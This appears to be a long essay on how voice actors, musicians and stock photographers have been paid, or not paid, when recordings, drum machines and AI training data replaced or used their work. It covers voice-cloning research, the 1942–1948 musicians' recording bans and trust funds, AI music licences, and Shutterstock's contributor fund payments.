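In 2017, a developer who wanted a natural-sounding artificial voice needed a lot of speech from one person. Shen, Pang and colleagues (2017), in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions*, trained Google's Tacotron 2 on 24.6 hours of recordings by a single professional speaker. Listeners rated the system's naturalness at 4.53 out of 5, against 4.58 for her own recordings. The system could speak only in her voice. If she had stopped recording after ten hours, the developer would have had to use less speech or start again with someone else.

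Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, separately trained two parts of a speech system. The first was trained to tell people apart from short clips of 18,000 speakers, and could turn a new speaker's clip into a list of numbers describing the voice. The second was trained to read text aloud in the voice those numbers described. The system could imitate someone it had never encountered from about five seconds of speech, while earlier systems had needed tens of minutes.

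The copies were still imperfect. Listeners rated the similarity of two real recordings at 4.67 out of 5 when both were of the same person, and at 2.25 when they were of different people of the same gender. The copies scored 3.28, a little less than halfway between the two.

*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a system from Alibaba's Qwen team that can copy a voice from three seconds of recorded speech. The team released its models for anyone to use. More general systems are also gaining voice copying. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) added one small component to a model that generates video with sound. On 674 test cases, the model's copies were closer to the original speakers' voices than those of five specialised speech systems.

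This takes away much of a voice actor's bargaining power. Almost any professional has more than three seconds of speech online, in a showreel, an advertisement or an audiobook sample, so refusing to record no longer prevents someone from copying their voice. The actor can still sell permission, but it is valuable only where copying the voice without it would expose the buyer to legal liability or damage its reputation.

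Some companies still want longer recordings, such as the day's work behind each of Carroll's replicas. The experiments mostly measure whether a copy sounds like the right person and pronounces the words correctly, which is weak evidence of whether it can act. A developer may also want a day of clean recordings because they make a better product, even though three seconds would produce a recognisable copy. The Qwen team did a final round of training on particular speakers to make their voices more natural and expressive.

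AI systems still need a great deal of human speech to learn the general skill of speaking, but no particular person has to supply it. The Qwen team used more than 5 million hours of speech. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (Guan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used 100,000 hours from Emilia, a 2024 collection, and compares it with about twenty others. On an English test, the VoxMel system's copies of voices scored 0.738 for similarity to the original speaker, where 1 is a perfect match, and the Qwen system's scored 0.714. In Chinese, the Qwen system did slightly better, with 0.770 against 0.755.

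These systems differ in design and in the languages they cover, so the comparison doesn't prove the extra speech was wasted. In another family of models in the same table, the English score rose from 0.652 to 0.718 when the training speech increased from 167,000 hours to 1 million, although the newer model was also about twice as large. Still, a speech collection from 2024 was enough to train a model that achieved one of the best results of late 2026. Guan and colleagues then raised the model's English score to 0.753 by training it on its own scored attempts.

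An actor who contributes 50 hours of speech to a collection of 100,000 hours supplies 0.05 percent of it, and 0.001 percent of a collection of 5 million hours. One woman recorded all of the roughly 25 hours of speech used to train Tacotron 2, a text-to-speech system from 2017.

Developers can also create voices that don't belong to any real person. Jia and colleagues found that randomly choosing the numbers that represent a voice produced voices unlike those of the speakers in the training data. One version of the Qwen system creates a voice from a written description. A customer who wants a warm voice that sounds about forty therefore doesn't need to license one from an actor.

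### Removing one person's work

The most direct way to measure a creator's contribution is to train a model with and without the creator's work and compare the results. This is rarely practical for large models because each creator requires another training run. *ARIA* (2026), which examines how to trace AI-generated music back to the songs that influenced it, treats such retraining as infeasible for the audio model it studied.

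Simple arithmetic shows why the result would usually be tiny. Kang and colleagues found that a language model's error closely follows the formula

error = B ÷ D^β + E,

where D is the amount of training text, E is the error that would remain with unlimited text, and B and β are constants. Suppose β is 0.3, and a novelist's 2 million words make up about 2.7 million tokens in a collection of 200 billion. That is 0.00135 percent of the text. Removing it would raise the part of the error that depends on data by about 0.3 × 0.00135 percent, or 0.0004 percent. When Kang and colleagues used the formula to predict the results of real training runs with 200 billion tokens, it was off by 0.41 percent on average, about a thousand times as much. Even if the novelist's contribution is real, no one could reliably detect it in the model's overall performance.

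Removing a novelist's books from the training data might have a small effect on a model's average performance but a much larger one on its ability to imitate that novelist. Researchers therefore try to estimate how much each training work influenced a given output, and some have proposed using the estimates to pay royalties. The estimates aren't yet good enough for this. *ARIA* found that different methods gave substantially different estimates for the same audio model, and that some estimates hardly depended on which output they were meant to explain. If a music company used such estimates to divide royalties, a songwriter's income could depend on which method the company chose.

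*TrueMuse* (Yu and Liu, 2026) tests whether existing methods can identify the sources of AI-generated music, including the songs behind an individual artist's style. Yu and Liu gave three music generators additional training on selected music, producing 648 models and more than 95,000 pieces of music. Because they knew what each model had trained on, they could check the methods' answers. Results varied widely between settings, and no method was reliable in all of them.

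*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) describes two alternatives. One is to search for training works that resemble an output, though resemblance doesn't prove influence. The other is to record which music the system uses as input each time it generates something. This gives a clear basis for payment only when a particular work goes into a particular output, which is true of digital replicas but not of the blended voice of the ten actors in the earlier example.

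A contributor matters much more when the rest of the collection contains little similar work. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 hours in a speech collection are in Irish, recorded by ten actors who contributed 10 hours each. Removing one actor takes away 0.01 percent of the collection but 10 percent of the Irish. Jia and colleagues trained the part of their system that recognises voices only on North American speakers, and they blamed this for some of the system's poor similarity scores on a mostly British set of voices. Adding a few hundred British speakers might have helped more than adding another few thousand Americans.

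Model collapse also removes rare material first. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that collapse would most harm communities with little data and calls for protected collections of guaranteed human material. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas likewise conclude that synthetic data can't fully replace varied, real-world data for unusual cases and new fields. This strengthens the case for paying people who supply rare material, but a protected collection only has to be made once.

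### Small expert-made collections

Developers also use small collections to teach specific skills after a model has learned from a large one. In *It's All Training*, the two models trained on human-written text couldn't produce valid answers to multiple-choice questions at first. They could after further training on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 exam questions, which added only 0.2 percent to the computing work. Experts don't necessarily have to write such a collection, since the model trained on synthetic text learned the same format from AI-written questions.

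Small collections also supply specialised knowledge. When early tests revealed gaps, the researchers added 8,698 articles on law, medicine and chemistry. They also took about 3,000 mathematics problems and changed the numbers to produce many more. People had written the original material in both cases, and AI or simple software generated more from it. An expert who writes 3,000 good problems may therefore do work that a company would once have hired many people to do.

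Developers also hire experts to demonstrate step-by-step reasoning. *It's All Training* tested the value of these demonstrations by training the 600-million-parameter model again without the reasoning steps in its data. The model's score on open-ended questions fell from 24.3 to 22.0 percent. Most of the loss was in truthfulness and in specialised reasoning about nuclear science, while factual recall hardly changed. But AI had written those steps too, after learning from the output of a stronger system. The experiment shows that demonstrations of reasoning are useful and that developers can get some of them without paying experts. It is weaker evidence about the strongest models, because their developers have no better system to learn from.

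Spending on commissioned data suggests that demand for experts is still large. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put the revenue of Mercor, the company that hired Katya, at $450 million a year. They explain that developers commission data when the data they need doesn't exist yet. Once it exists, the commission ends, as Katya found after two days. Experts as a group may have steady work as developers move from one missing skill to the next, while each expert has to keep finding new projects.

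Some needs for new work recur because facts go out of date, and a model can't learn about a new event from an old archive. But an update can be small. *It's All Training* added only 130 documents on recent events, new AI research and the model itself. Journalists are better placed to meet this need than voice actors, whose existing recordings don't become outdated in the same way.

Developers may also need new human judgements for each model, since each one produces different output. The Qwen team collected listeners' preferences between speech samples and trained its system to produce the kind they preferred. Judging the samples requires a good ear but not a distinctive voice, so many people can do it. In the next stage of training, the team replaced the listeners with automatic rules.

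## Recorded music: what displaced musicians were paid

In 1926 about 22,000 musicians worked in American theatres, most of them accompanying silent films. That year Warner Brothers began showing films with recorded soundtracks. *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953), a history of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), puts the number of theatre musicians at a little over 19,000 in 1929, fewer than 14,000 in 1930 and 4,100 in 1934. The union spent much of the next two decades trying to get money from the recordings that had replaced its members, and funds that grew out of this effort still pay musicians.

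### How recordings replaced live players

A fifteen-piece orchestra at $60 a week per player cost a theatre $46,800 a year. Sound equipment cost between $9,000 and $15,000, so it could pay for itself within four months, before running costs. *The Birth of the Talkies* quotes a 1931 study in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that sound film had displaced 9,885 musicians in two years, about half of those working in theatres. The number working in New York theatres fell from 3,200 in 1928 to 1,500 in 1931. One pianist in the study, who had averaged $40 a week in a small theatre, lost the job in October 1930, and the family sometimes didn't know where the next day's food would come from.

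The Great Depression began in the same years and made it harder for these musicians to find other work. It probably doesn't explain most of the job losses in theatres, since the film industry did well in the first years of the Depression. Film projectionists gained jobs, because a sound projector needed two licensed operators, while a silent one had needed one operator and a boy helper. But theatres didn't hire their former musicians for these jobs.

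Leiter estimates that sound film created about 200 jobs for musicians recording soundtracks, paying $500 a week, more than eight times the theatre wage. The Auckland Star's *Talkie Victims* (1930) put the number higher, at 400 players in New York and Hollywood, who supplied the music for films that were then repeated across the country 17,000 to 20,000 times. Even 400 studio jobs would be one for every 45 theatre jobs that disappeared between 1926 and 1934. Hundreds of musicians travelled to Los Angeles to look for studio work, and most had to go home.

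Some local unions won payments for players who were losing their jobs. According to Local 802 AFM's *Musicians vs. the Talkies*, strikes in St. Louis in 1927 secured seven weeks' full pay for cinema musicians who were no longer playing. Some members wanted the whole union to stop recording for films. Joseph Weber, the AFM's president, refused because he thought the studios would lure good players out of the union with guaranteed annual salaries. The AFM instead spent nearly $1 million over two years on a publicity campaign against "canned" music. More than three million people returned coupons supporting live music in theatres, but the theatres kept their sound equipment.

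In the 1930s radio stations and jukebox owners also came to rely on records. The union tried to restrict this use, for example by having companies label some records for home use only. Mars (2016) explains in *The Silence Was Deafening* that this failed after a 1940 court decision held that performers' property rights in a recording ended once the record was sold. A station could buy one copy and play it as often as it liked. From then on, the only real control musicians had was to refuse to record.

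### The recording ban of 1942 to 1944

James Petrillo, who became president of the AFM in 1940, argued that musicians had a special claim to compensation because they made the records that radio stations played instead of hiring bands. Icemen, by contrast, had not built the refrigerators that replaced them. A voice actor who records speech for an AI developer could make the same argument.

Broadcasters rejected the union's argument. The National Association of Broadcasters' *Petrillo Hearing Before Senate Sub-Committee* (1943) pointed out that the union had grown from fewer than 10,000 members, when the phonograph was new, to 138,000. Petrillo couldn't give concrete examples of musicians whom radio had displaced, and many members had other occupations. The broadcasters also objected to owing anything to people they had never employed, and the record companies later made much the same objection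 during the negotiations.

In June 1942 Petrillo told the record companies that AFM members would stop making records on August 1, but he made no demand. In January 1943 a senator asked him several times what the union wanted, and he answered, "We want more work." The following month the union proposed that the companies pay a fee for each record its members made, with the money going into a fund to reduce unemployment among musicians. The companies refused.

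The union's leverage came from its control over who could record. According to NAB Reports (1948), a record-industry witness told Congress that year that the AFM had a monopoly on the country's competent musicians. Members who broke the ban risked expulsion, which would bar them from the unionised venues where professionals earned most of their money. Record companies could therefore find very few good instrumentalists willing to record.

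The companies used the weeks of notice before the strike to record as much as they could, as *World War II and the ASCAP and Musicians Strikes* describes, and then released the stockpile gradually. They also reissued older records, including Frank Sinatra's "All or Nothing at All", which became a bigger hit the second time. Other records used singers to imitate the missing instruments, until Petrillo warned leading vocalists that the union would remember it. A wartime shortage of shellac, the resin used to make records, limited how many the companies could press, which helped their stocks last longer.

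A company with 100 unreleased recordings that puts out five a month can go twenty months without a new session, and longer if it adds reissues. But its stockpile contains no songs written after the ban began, and record buyers wanted the latest hits. The ban therefore did little damage at first and more as time went on.

The musicians' strike did the most damage to companies with small stockpiles of recordings. Decca settled in September 1943, and other companies, including the young label Capitol, accepted similar terms. Decca could then record almost all the new songs, while its larger competitors, Columbia and RCA Victor, could not.

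Columbia and RCA Victor hoped that the government would end the ban. In June 1944 the National War Labor Board ordered the musicians back to work, but told the companies to negotiate over payments to a fund. The union refused. In October President Roosevelt asked Petrillo to comply, and Petrillo refused again because almost all the other companies had already signed. By then the government had raised the shellac quotas, so Decca could sell more of its new records. The violinist Jascha Heifetz, who had long been exclusive to RCA Victor, left to sign with Decca. Leiter believes that Columbia and RCA Victor changed their minds mainly because they feared losing more artists. They settled in November 1944, more than 27 months after the ban began.

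The agreements, which eventually covered about 600 companies, set a royalty of a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record, rising to five cents on a two-dollar record. The royalty was 2.5 percent of the price on more expensive records and 3 percent of revenue on recordings that companies leased to radio stations as a library.

The ban worked because old recordings couldn't fully replace new ones, and because each company had to worry about what its competitors were releasing. The same tactic would be weaker against a developer of music-generating AI, whose system can produce new songs during a strike.

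### How little it came to per musician

By the end of 1947 the companies had paid in a little over $4.5 million. The union controlled the money and spent nearly all of it between 1947 and 1950 on almost 19,000 free performances, including teenage dances, parades and concerts in places such as veterans' hospitals and schools. It did not pay royalties to the musicians who had made the records. Local branches hired their own members to perform. In the first allocation, branches received $10.43 per member, but the three largest received that amount only for their first 5,000 members and $2 for each additional member.

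The AFM had about 136,000 members during the ban, according to Jacobin's *When Musicians Went on Strike — and Won* (2022). Dividing $4.5 million equally among them would have given each about $33, or roughly $8 a year. In 1946 the union minimum for a three-hour recording session was $41.25.

Many members didn't depend on music, so an equal division may understate what the fund could have done for those who did. About 17,000 theatre jobs had disappeared by the early 1930s. If the union had divided all the money among that many displaced musicians, each would have received about $265, a little over four weeks' pay at the old theatre wage of $60 a week. Theatres had paid their musicians almost $1 million a week in 1929, so four years of royalties would have covered less than five weeks of that payroll.

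The fund was small mainly because the royalty was low. If a 35-cent record sold a million copies, the fund received $2,500. Ten musicians recording it in one session at the 1946 scale would have earned $412.50 between them. The ordinary members of the band, known as sidemen, had no right to anything more from the company, so beyond the session fee they had only whatever concert work their local branch gave them. The band leader usually had a separate contract that paid a royalty on sales.

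### The second ban and the trust fund

In 1947 Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted what employers could pay to unions. Under the act, a welfare fund needed equal representation of employers and the union, and it could benefit only employees of the companies that contributed. So the union couldn't keep running the recording fund alone, and the record contracts expired at the end of the year. Petrillo called a second recording ban, which began on January 1, 1948.

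This time the companies were better prepared, with enough unreleased recordings to supply the market for several years, except for new popular songs. Leiter thinks the large companies would have lost money if the ban had ended immediately, because so much of their stockpile would have gone to waste. Imports of foreign records grew, and some musicians recorded under false names. Smaller companies with less money were in a weaker position.

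The union also had reasons to settle, including that Congress might outlaw the ban. In December 1948 the two sides agreed on a royalty of 1 to 2.5 percent of a record's retail price. The money would go to the Music Performance Trust Fund, which an independent trustee would run for the public's benefit. Government lawyers found this arrangement legal because the trustee didn't represent the union. Session pay stayed at the 1946 level.

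The companies appointed Samuel Rosenbaum, a Philadelphia lawyer and former radio executive whom Petrillo also approved of. Wolf's *Who Paid for All those Free Concerts…?* describes how Rosenbaum travelled the country persuading towns and businesses to share the cost of concerts, so that the royalties paid for more work. The second ban preserved the royalty, but the union gave up control of the money.

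In 1955 the trust fund paid for more than 23,000 performances and 179,000 jobs, according to Variety (1956). A critical magazine article from 1956, quoted in Allegro's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), put the amount at $2.08 million, or about $11.60 for each of 179,000 "beneficiaries". Since both accounts give the same number, the 179,000 were probably jobs rather than people, and a musician who played ten concerts would have received only about $116 that year. The union had about a quarter of a million members in the early 1950s, so the money came to roughly $8 for each of them.

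### The session players' revolt

Jay Berliner, the session musician who wrote the Allegro article, calls Petrillo the enemy of the recording musicians. The two bans kept them from recording for a third of the 1940s, and most of the royalties they had given up work to win went to others. Berliner claims that most people paid from the original fund were part-timers who made their living outside music.

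In the 1950s the fund also began to take money that session players could otherwise have received as pay. Los Angeles members told Variety that the union's latest agreement with the record companies had raised payments to the fund instead of wages. Union officials replied that members contributed nothing, because the companies paid the royalties. But a dollar paid to the fund cost a company as much as a dollar in wages, so the royalties could still reduce what members were paid.

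Such payments could also reduce musicians' work, as happened in television. In 1951 Petrillo negotiated a fee of 5 percent of a show's budget, which a producer had to pay into the fund before hiring any musicians. By 1955, Berliner writes, 80 percent of those shows used recorded library music from overseas instead. Producers could avoid the fee by not hiring musicians, so it didn't discourage them from using recordings. A levy on the recordings themselves, such as the royalty on records, doesn't have this problem.

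Session players in Los Angeles sued the AFM for $15 million and formed a rival union, the Musicians Guild of America, which in 1958 won the right to bargain for television musicians. The AFM persuaded the Guild's members to return in 1961. In exchange, it agreed that half of the money due to the trust fund would go instead to the musicians who played on the records. It also promised recording musicians a vote on their contracts and set up a pension plan for musicians without a regular employer.

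The Sound Recording Special Payments Fund now makes these payments. According to its *Main Annual Distribution*, a musician receives a share each year based on the scale wages that record companies reported for that musician over the previous five calendar years. If eligible wages in that period total $50 million and the fund has $5 million to distribute, a violinist who earned $20,000 in scale wages would receive $2,000, regardless of how well the records sold. This leaves aside the adjustments the fund makes for each year. A violinist who has stopped recording receives less each year and eventually nothing.

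Payments from the Sound Recording Special Payments Fund depend on record companies reporting their sales correctly, and are not royalties on particular recordings. In 2013 the fund distributed $7,785,000 from a settlement with major record companies over audit claims for years up to 2011, according to the Chicago Federation of Musicians' *The Sound Recording Special Payments Fund Announces a Special Distribution*. Individual session players would have had little chance of checking the companies' accounts themselves.

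American session players have a legal right to royalties when satellite radio and some online services play their recordings. The law gives half of these royalties to the owner of the recording, usually a record company, 45 percent to the featured artist and 5 percent to session musicians and backing singers. The AFM and SAG-AFTRA run a fund that pays out the 5 percent. MusicRow's *AFM, SAG-AFTRA Announce Record-Breaking Royalty Payments For Session Musicians, Singers* (2020) reported payments averaging $1,500 to more than 42,000 people, when the pandemic had stopped most live work. Griffin's *AFM & SAG-AFTRA Fund Distributes Record $91 Million In Royalties* (2023) reported that the total had risen to over $91 million. Performers don't have to belong to a union to be paid, and an old recording can keep earning royalties as long as these services play it.

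### Victory or welfare fund

Mars, a lawyer for the AFM's New York branch, considers the first ban an overwhelming success and says that musicians owe Petrillo a huge debt. Jacobin presents the ban as a model for musicians who want more money from streaming services, and calls the resulting fund the largest employer of musicians in the country for decades. Rosenbaum liked to boast of this too, though Wolf isn't sure it was true. The fund may well have provided the most jobs, but few people could live on jobs that paid about $12.

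The Music Performance Trust Fund says it has distributed about $630 million since 1948. It survived the change from records to CDs. Downloading and piracy nearly ruined it, but new agreements on streaming revenue helped its budget grow to five times its lowest level. According to its *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025), the fund made $4.57 million in grants in the year to April 2025 and supported 4,728 free performances. That is about $970 a performance, and a local sponsor often pays part of the cost as well.

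After inflation, though, the fund distributes less than a fifth of what it did in 1955, when it gave out $2.08 million, or roughly $25 million in 2025 dollars. It also supports only about a fifth as many performances. Three companies provide about 97 percent of the money it receives from record labels, so its future depends on a few contracts.

The fund was never large enough to restore the jobs that recordings replaced. Theatres employed around 5,000 musicians for two decades after 1930. In 1949, only 501 of more than 2,100 AM radio stations employed musicians steadily year-round. Those stations paid their 2,450 staff musicians $10.75 million that year, or nearly $4,400 each. That was more than twice the record royalties the union had collected between 1943 and 1947.

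The royalties met some of the conditions for a sustainable income, since they recurred, outlasted several changes in technology and reached ordinary musicians as well as stars, but they were too small. The amount seems to have been partly a matter of choice, since a royalty of 10 percent would have raised several times as much, but companies could have responded to a much higher royalty by making fewer records or recording abroad. Through the ban, the union won a right to share in the sales of recordings, which other workers replaced by machines rarely had. A stronger union might still not have won enough to replace 17,000 theatre wages.

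### Drum machines and sample libraries

Unlike a record, which can only repeat what musicians played in the studio, a drum machine can play rhythms that no drummer ever performed. Since 1980, when the American designer Roger Linn released the LM-1, drum machines have been able to do this with recordings of real drums. A drummer records each drum and cymbal separately, and the user arranges the sounds into any pattern. Sample libraries do the same with other instruments. A violinist might record every note at several volumes and with several kinds of bowing, so that a composer can later play a violin part on a keyboard.

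Recording for sample libraries is the closest musicians came to selling training data before AI. The player supplies small pieces of sound rather than a finished performance, and the buyer can use them to make music that competes with the player. A composer using a sample library still has to write the part, while an AI system also learns how musicians put the pieces together.

Whether a player earns anything after the session depends on the contract with the company that makes the machine or library. The Special Payments Fund doesn't cover this work, because it draws on record companies' revenue and pays only musicians whom those companies have named in session reports. If a producer makes a hit with a drum machine, the report lists the guitarist and bassist who came to the studio, but not the drummer who recorded the machine's sounds years earlier.

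Suppose a drummer receives $1,000 for recording the samples for a drum machine, and producers use the machine on 5,000 songs. If one song in fifty would otherwise have had a live drummer at $300, drummers lose 100 sessions worth $30,000. The drummer who made the samples might lose one or two of those sessions and still come out ahead. A royalty of $1 on each of 5,000 machines sold would earn that drummer another $5,000. The other drummers would still bear almost the whole loss and receive nothing.

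The data externality also divided Petrillo from the session players. Session players wanted royalties to go to the people on the recordings, while Petrillo wanted them to support musicians whose work the recordings replaced. A contributor fund for AI training follows the session players' approach, so it pays displaced creative workers only if their own work is in the data. A levy on AI output that paid for new work would be closer to Petrillo's fund. It would reach more of the people who lose jobs, but each would get less, and those who supplied the data might object as the Los Angeles musicians did.

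### Licences for AI music

Record companies sued the developers of music generators, which produce songs from a written description, for training on their recordings without permission, but have since begun to sell licences. Universal Music settled with the developer Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music reached agreements with Udio and its competitor Suno the following month. Warner said its artists and songwriters would be able to choose whether AI-generated music could use their names, voices and compositions.

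Featured artists are in the best position to benefit. They have royalty contracts with their labels, and fans may pay specifically for a song in a particular singer's voice. Such a song is a digital replica, which the singer can refuse to allow. How much artists receive from a training licence depends on what their contracts say about that income and on how the label divides a payment that covers thousands of recordings.

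Session players usually have neither a royalty contract nor a recognisable name to withhold. A guitarist may have played on hundreds of songs in a licensed catalogue, but the record company generally owns the recordings and can license them without asking. The royalties that satellite and online radio must pay by law don't apply, because they cover playing recordings, not training on them. Session players therefore have to rely on union agreements. Contributions to the trust fund under these agreements depend on physical sales, digital revenue such as streaming, and designated kinds of licensing. Income from AI licences would add to the fund only if it falls into one of these categories or the union negotiates a new one.

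Even if session performers had a fixed share, it might not be worth much to each of them. Suppose a label receives $50 million a year from AI licences and divides it in the same way as satellite radio royalties. Featured artists would receive $22.5 million and session performers $2.5 million, or about $60 a year for each of the 42,000 session performers who received royalties in 2020. If the licences were worth ten times as much, each would receive about $600, which would be a welcome supplement to their other income but would not replace it.

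If AI income went through the Special Payments Fund under its current rules, a guitarist who last recorded in 2015 would get nothing in 2026, even if a generator had been trained on a hundred of their recordings. The money would go to musicians who still get session work, which AI may be reducing. Satellite radio royalties are based on the recording rather than recent wages, so a similar rule for AI income would pay this guitarist too.

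Session players would probably need to win such terms through collective bargaining, with less leverage than they had in 1944. Columbia and RCA Victor gave in because they needed new recordings that only union members could make. A label can license its existing catalogue to an AI developer without making new recordings. The union's best opportunity is to bargain while the labels still need musicians for new records, and to make a share of AI income a condition of playing on them.

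## Stock photography: falling prices and payments for AI training

Petrillo could stop the supply of new records because nearly every competent musician in America belonged to his union, but nobody has had that kind of control over photographs. Since 2000, anyone with a camera has been able to supply stock libraries. Stock photographers had faced falling prices for two decades before image generators arrived, and they were among the first creative workers to receive regular payments for training data.

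### How microstock lowered prices

In the 1990s, stock libraries dealt mostly with professionals they had selected. Customers often paid for a single use, such as a magazine cover, and a licence could cost hundreds of dollars. iStockphoto, a Canadian website that opened in 2000, let anyone upload pictures and sold them for about a dollar. This was the beginning of microstock, the online sale of stock photographs in bulk, at very low prices, from anyone who wants to supply them. Most microstock licences are "royalty-free", which means the customer pays once and can reuse the picture without further fees. The photographer still gets a share of that payment, usually 15 to 40 percent according to *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (2023).

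Many customers now pay by subscription. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, give the example of a customer who pays $30 a month for ten pictures. The large stock platform they studied pays photographers 33 percent of the price, so the photographer would earn about $1 per download. Because the platform charges the same price for every picture, photographers can't charge more for better ones or win customers by charging less.

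Commoditisation happens when sellers' products become interchangeable, so that prices fall towards cost. In the earlier example, it happened because two voice actors undercut each other. Stock photographers mostly couldn't do that, since the libraries set the prices. But they could upload the same picture to several libraries, which then had to compete for customers, and every upload made other pictures on the same subject harder to find.

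Shutterstock (2017) reported 225,000 contributors, 125 million pictures and more than 5.5 downloads a second. That is roughly 173 million downloads a year, or 1.4 for each picture. The following year, a photographer commenting under an article by Struck said that 1.2 million pictures were arriving every week and that most individual contributors were earning less.

Shutterstock had 615 million pictures by 2023. Customers made 453 million paid downloads in 2025, according to Shutterstock (2026). That is at most 0.74 downloads per picture, and probably fewer, because the library has grown since 2023 and the downloads now include those of Envato, which Shutterstock bought in 2024.

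Suppose a photographer has 5,000 pictures that sell at the average rate and earns 25 cents per download. The photographer's annual income falls from about $1,740 in 2017 to $920 in 2025, even though the payment per download hasn't changed. Earning $1,740 again would take about 9,400 pictures. Many photographers responded by uploading more, which made the problem worse for everyone else.

### The change of June 2020

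Until 2020, Shutterstock set its payment per download by tiers based on each contributor's lifetime earnings. Inside Imaging reported that newcomers received 25 cents when a subscriber downloaded a picture, and 81 cents for a small or medium picture that a customer bought on demand. Under this system, photographers who had sold for many years kept their higher rates permanently.

In June 2020 Shutterstock replaced these payments with a percentage of the price. MyStockPhoto, a website for stock photographers, lists six levels, from 15 percent for up to 100 downloads a year to 40 percent for more than 25,000. The count restarts every January, so a photographer who has sold 100,000 pictures over a career goes back to 15 percent.

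If a company pays $200 a month for 750 downloads and uses all of them, each picture costs it about 27 cents. A photographer on a 15 percent royalty would receive 4 cents, although CyberStock's *Adobe Stock vs Shutterstock Earnings 2026*, a blog post from a firm that sells software to photographers, says Shutterstock pays at least 10 cents. A photographer on 40 percent would receive 11 cents, less than half what a newcomer got under the old system. More expensive licences could pay better than before. A picture that costs the customer $3 earns 45 cents at the lowest level. How much a photographer lost therefore depended on which customers bought the pictures, and Shutterstock decided which plans to offer.

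Photographers had little recourse when Shutterstock cut their pay. Subscribers could get money back through the company's settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, but contributors had no similar process, according to PhotographyTalk's *The Shutterstock FTC Settlement Is the Smaller Scandal*.

### Who still earned well

According to Inside Imaging, stock photography was once the sole income of many photographers but later brought in only a few extra dollars. By 2017, Shutterstock had paid contributors a total of $500 million, an average of about $2,200 per contributor or $4 per picture. Earnings vary widely around these averages. On the platform that Goldberg and Lam studied, 73 percent of pictures had never sold.

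Photographers did better with subjects that others couldn't easily cover, such as a particular shop front. Before AI pictures arrived on that platform, customers had bought 82 percent of new pictures listed under brand names such as Starbucks or Chanel, which were mostly news and editorial images, but only 24 percent of those listed under other keywords.

Large portfolios also helped, but only if they were very large. At 0.74 downloads per picture, a contributor would need about 34,000 average pictures to reach the 25,000 downloads required for Shutterstock's top level. The company's licensing revenue in 2025 was about $1.74 per download. A photographer who received 40 percent of that on 25,000 downloads would earn about $17,400 before paying for cameras, models and travel. A few studios with hundreds of thousands of pictures could earn much more, but microstock had stopped being a sustainable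 source of income for ordinary contributors before AI pictures began to compete with it.

### The Shutterstock Contributor Fund

Shutterstock began selling its pictures as training data in 2021, and OpenAI was an early customer. When the two companies extended their partnership in October 2022, Shutterstock quoted OpenAI as calling the licensed data "critical" to training its image generator, DALL-E. Shutterstock introduced its contributor fund in the same announcement. It had already licensed photographers' work, relying on a clause in its terms of service that let it develop new products. According to Shutterstock's guidance for contributors, the first payments from the OpenAI deals followed in the last quarter of 2022.

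The fund receives money from AI developers who pay for datasets and from customers who download pictures made with Shutterstock's own AI generator. The datasets are collections of pictures, videos, music or 3D models on a theme such as food or traffic, with their descriptions and keywords. If a customer uses AI to edit an existing photograph, the royalty goes directly to the photographer.

Shutterstock says contributors receive an average of 20 percent of its revenue from data licences, divided according to how much of their content each dataset includes. If a developer paid $5 million for a dataset of 50 million pictures, the contributors would share $1 million, or 2 cents a picture. The pictures' quality and past sales do not affect this calculation.

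Shutterstock contributors have been able to opt out of AI training datasets since January 2023, and since August 2024 they have had separate settings for pictures and video. Opting out covers only future datasets, so it doesn't withdraw work that a developer has already bought. Shutterstock pays at irregular intervals, when enough money has built up. Contributors can't see which datasets included their work, so they have to trust the company's internal records.

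Since June 2023, Shutterstock has also accepted some pictures solely for use as data, including some it considers unsuitable for its ordinary marketplace. This gives photographers a use for rejected pictures, but it also means that AI developers don't need the skills that once set professionals apart. For example, a blurred photograph of a bus may be as useful to a self-driving car company as a beautiful one.

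### What the fund has paid

The best evidence on individual payments comes from the stock photographer Robert Kneschke. According to PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million*, Kneschke asked 58 other photographers what they had received from the fund in May 2023 and divided each payment by the number of pictures in that person's portfolio. The median was $0.0069 per picture and the average $0.0078. He multiplied the median by the 615 million pictures in Shutterstock's library to estimate that the company had paid out about $4.24 million.

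At the median rate, 10,000 pictures earned $69. A photographer would have needed about 4.35 million pictures, or 0.7 percent of the library, to earn $30,000 in one payment round. The median photographer in the survey had 2,112 pictures, which would have earned about $15. A single download at the old rate of 25 cents paid as much as the fund paid for 36 pictures.

The estimate for individual photographers is more reliable than the total. The sample is small, at 58 people, and respondents are probably more committed than most contributors. The total should also be calculated from the average instead of the median, which raises it to $4.8 million. Both calculations assume that the rest of the library earned at the same rate as these portfolios, although Shutterstock pays only for pictures in the datasets it has sold. One photographer with 1,480 pictures received $0.0378 per picture, more than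 five times the median, perhaps because the datasets included more of that portfolio.

Company accounts suggest that contributors received more than the survey indicates. Kaptur's *A Market on the Brink* puts Shutterstock's revenue from AI licensing at $104 million, apparently for 2024. If 20 percent of that went to the fund, contributors would have received about $21 million for the year, about two and a half times the total of two payments of $4.24 million. Later payments may have been larger, or the survey may have missed some of the highest earners.

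No later survey of similar detail seems to exist, and PhotographyTalk still relied on Kneschke's average when it discussed Shutterstock's later six-year agreement with OpenAI. But Shutterstock's accounts set an upper limit on what the fund can have paid. They report a revenue line, "Data, Distribution, and Services", that combines data licensing with other business, such as custom video production. Shutterstock's annual filing gives these figures, in millions of dollars:

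| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content (ordinary licences) | 737.3 | 760.0 | 786.7 |
| Data, Distribution, and Services | 137.3 | 175.3 | 203.3 |
| 20 percent of the data line | 27.5 | 35.1 | 40.7 |

If all the revenue in the 2025 data line had come from data licences, contributors would have received $40.7 million. Spread over 615 million pictures, that is 6.6 cents each, so 10,000 pictures would have earned about $660 in the year, and an income of $30,000 would have required more than 450,000 pictures. Content revenue grew because of the purchase of Envato, but the company reported continued weakness in the rest of that business.

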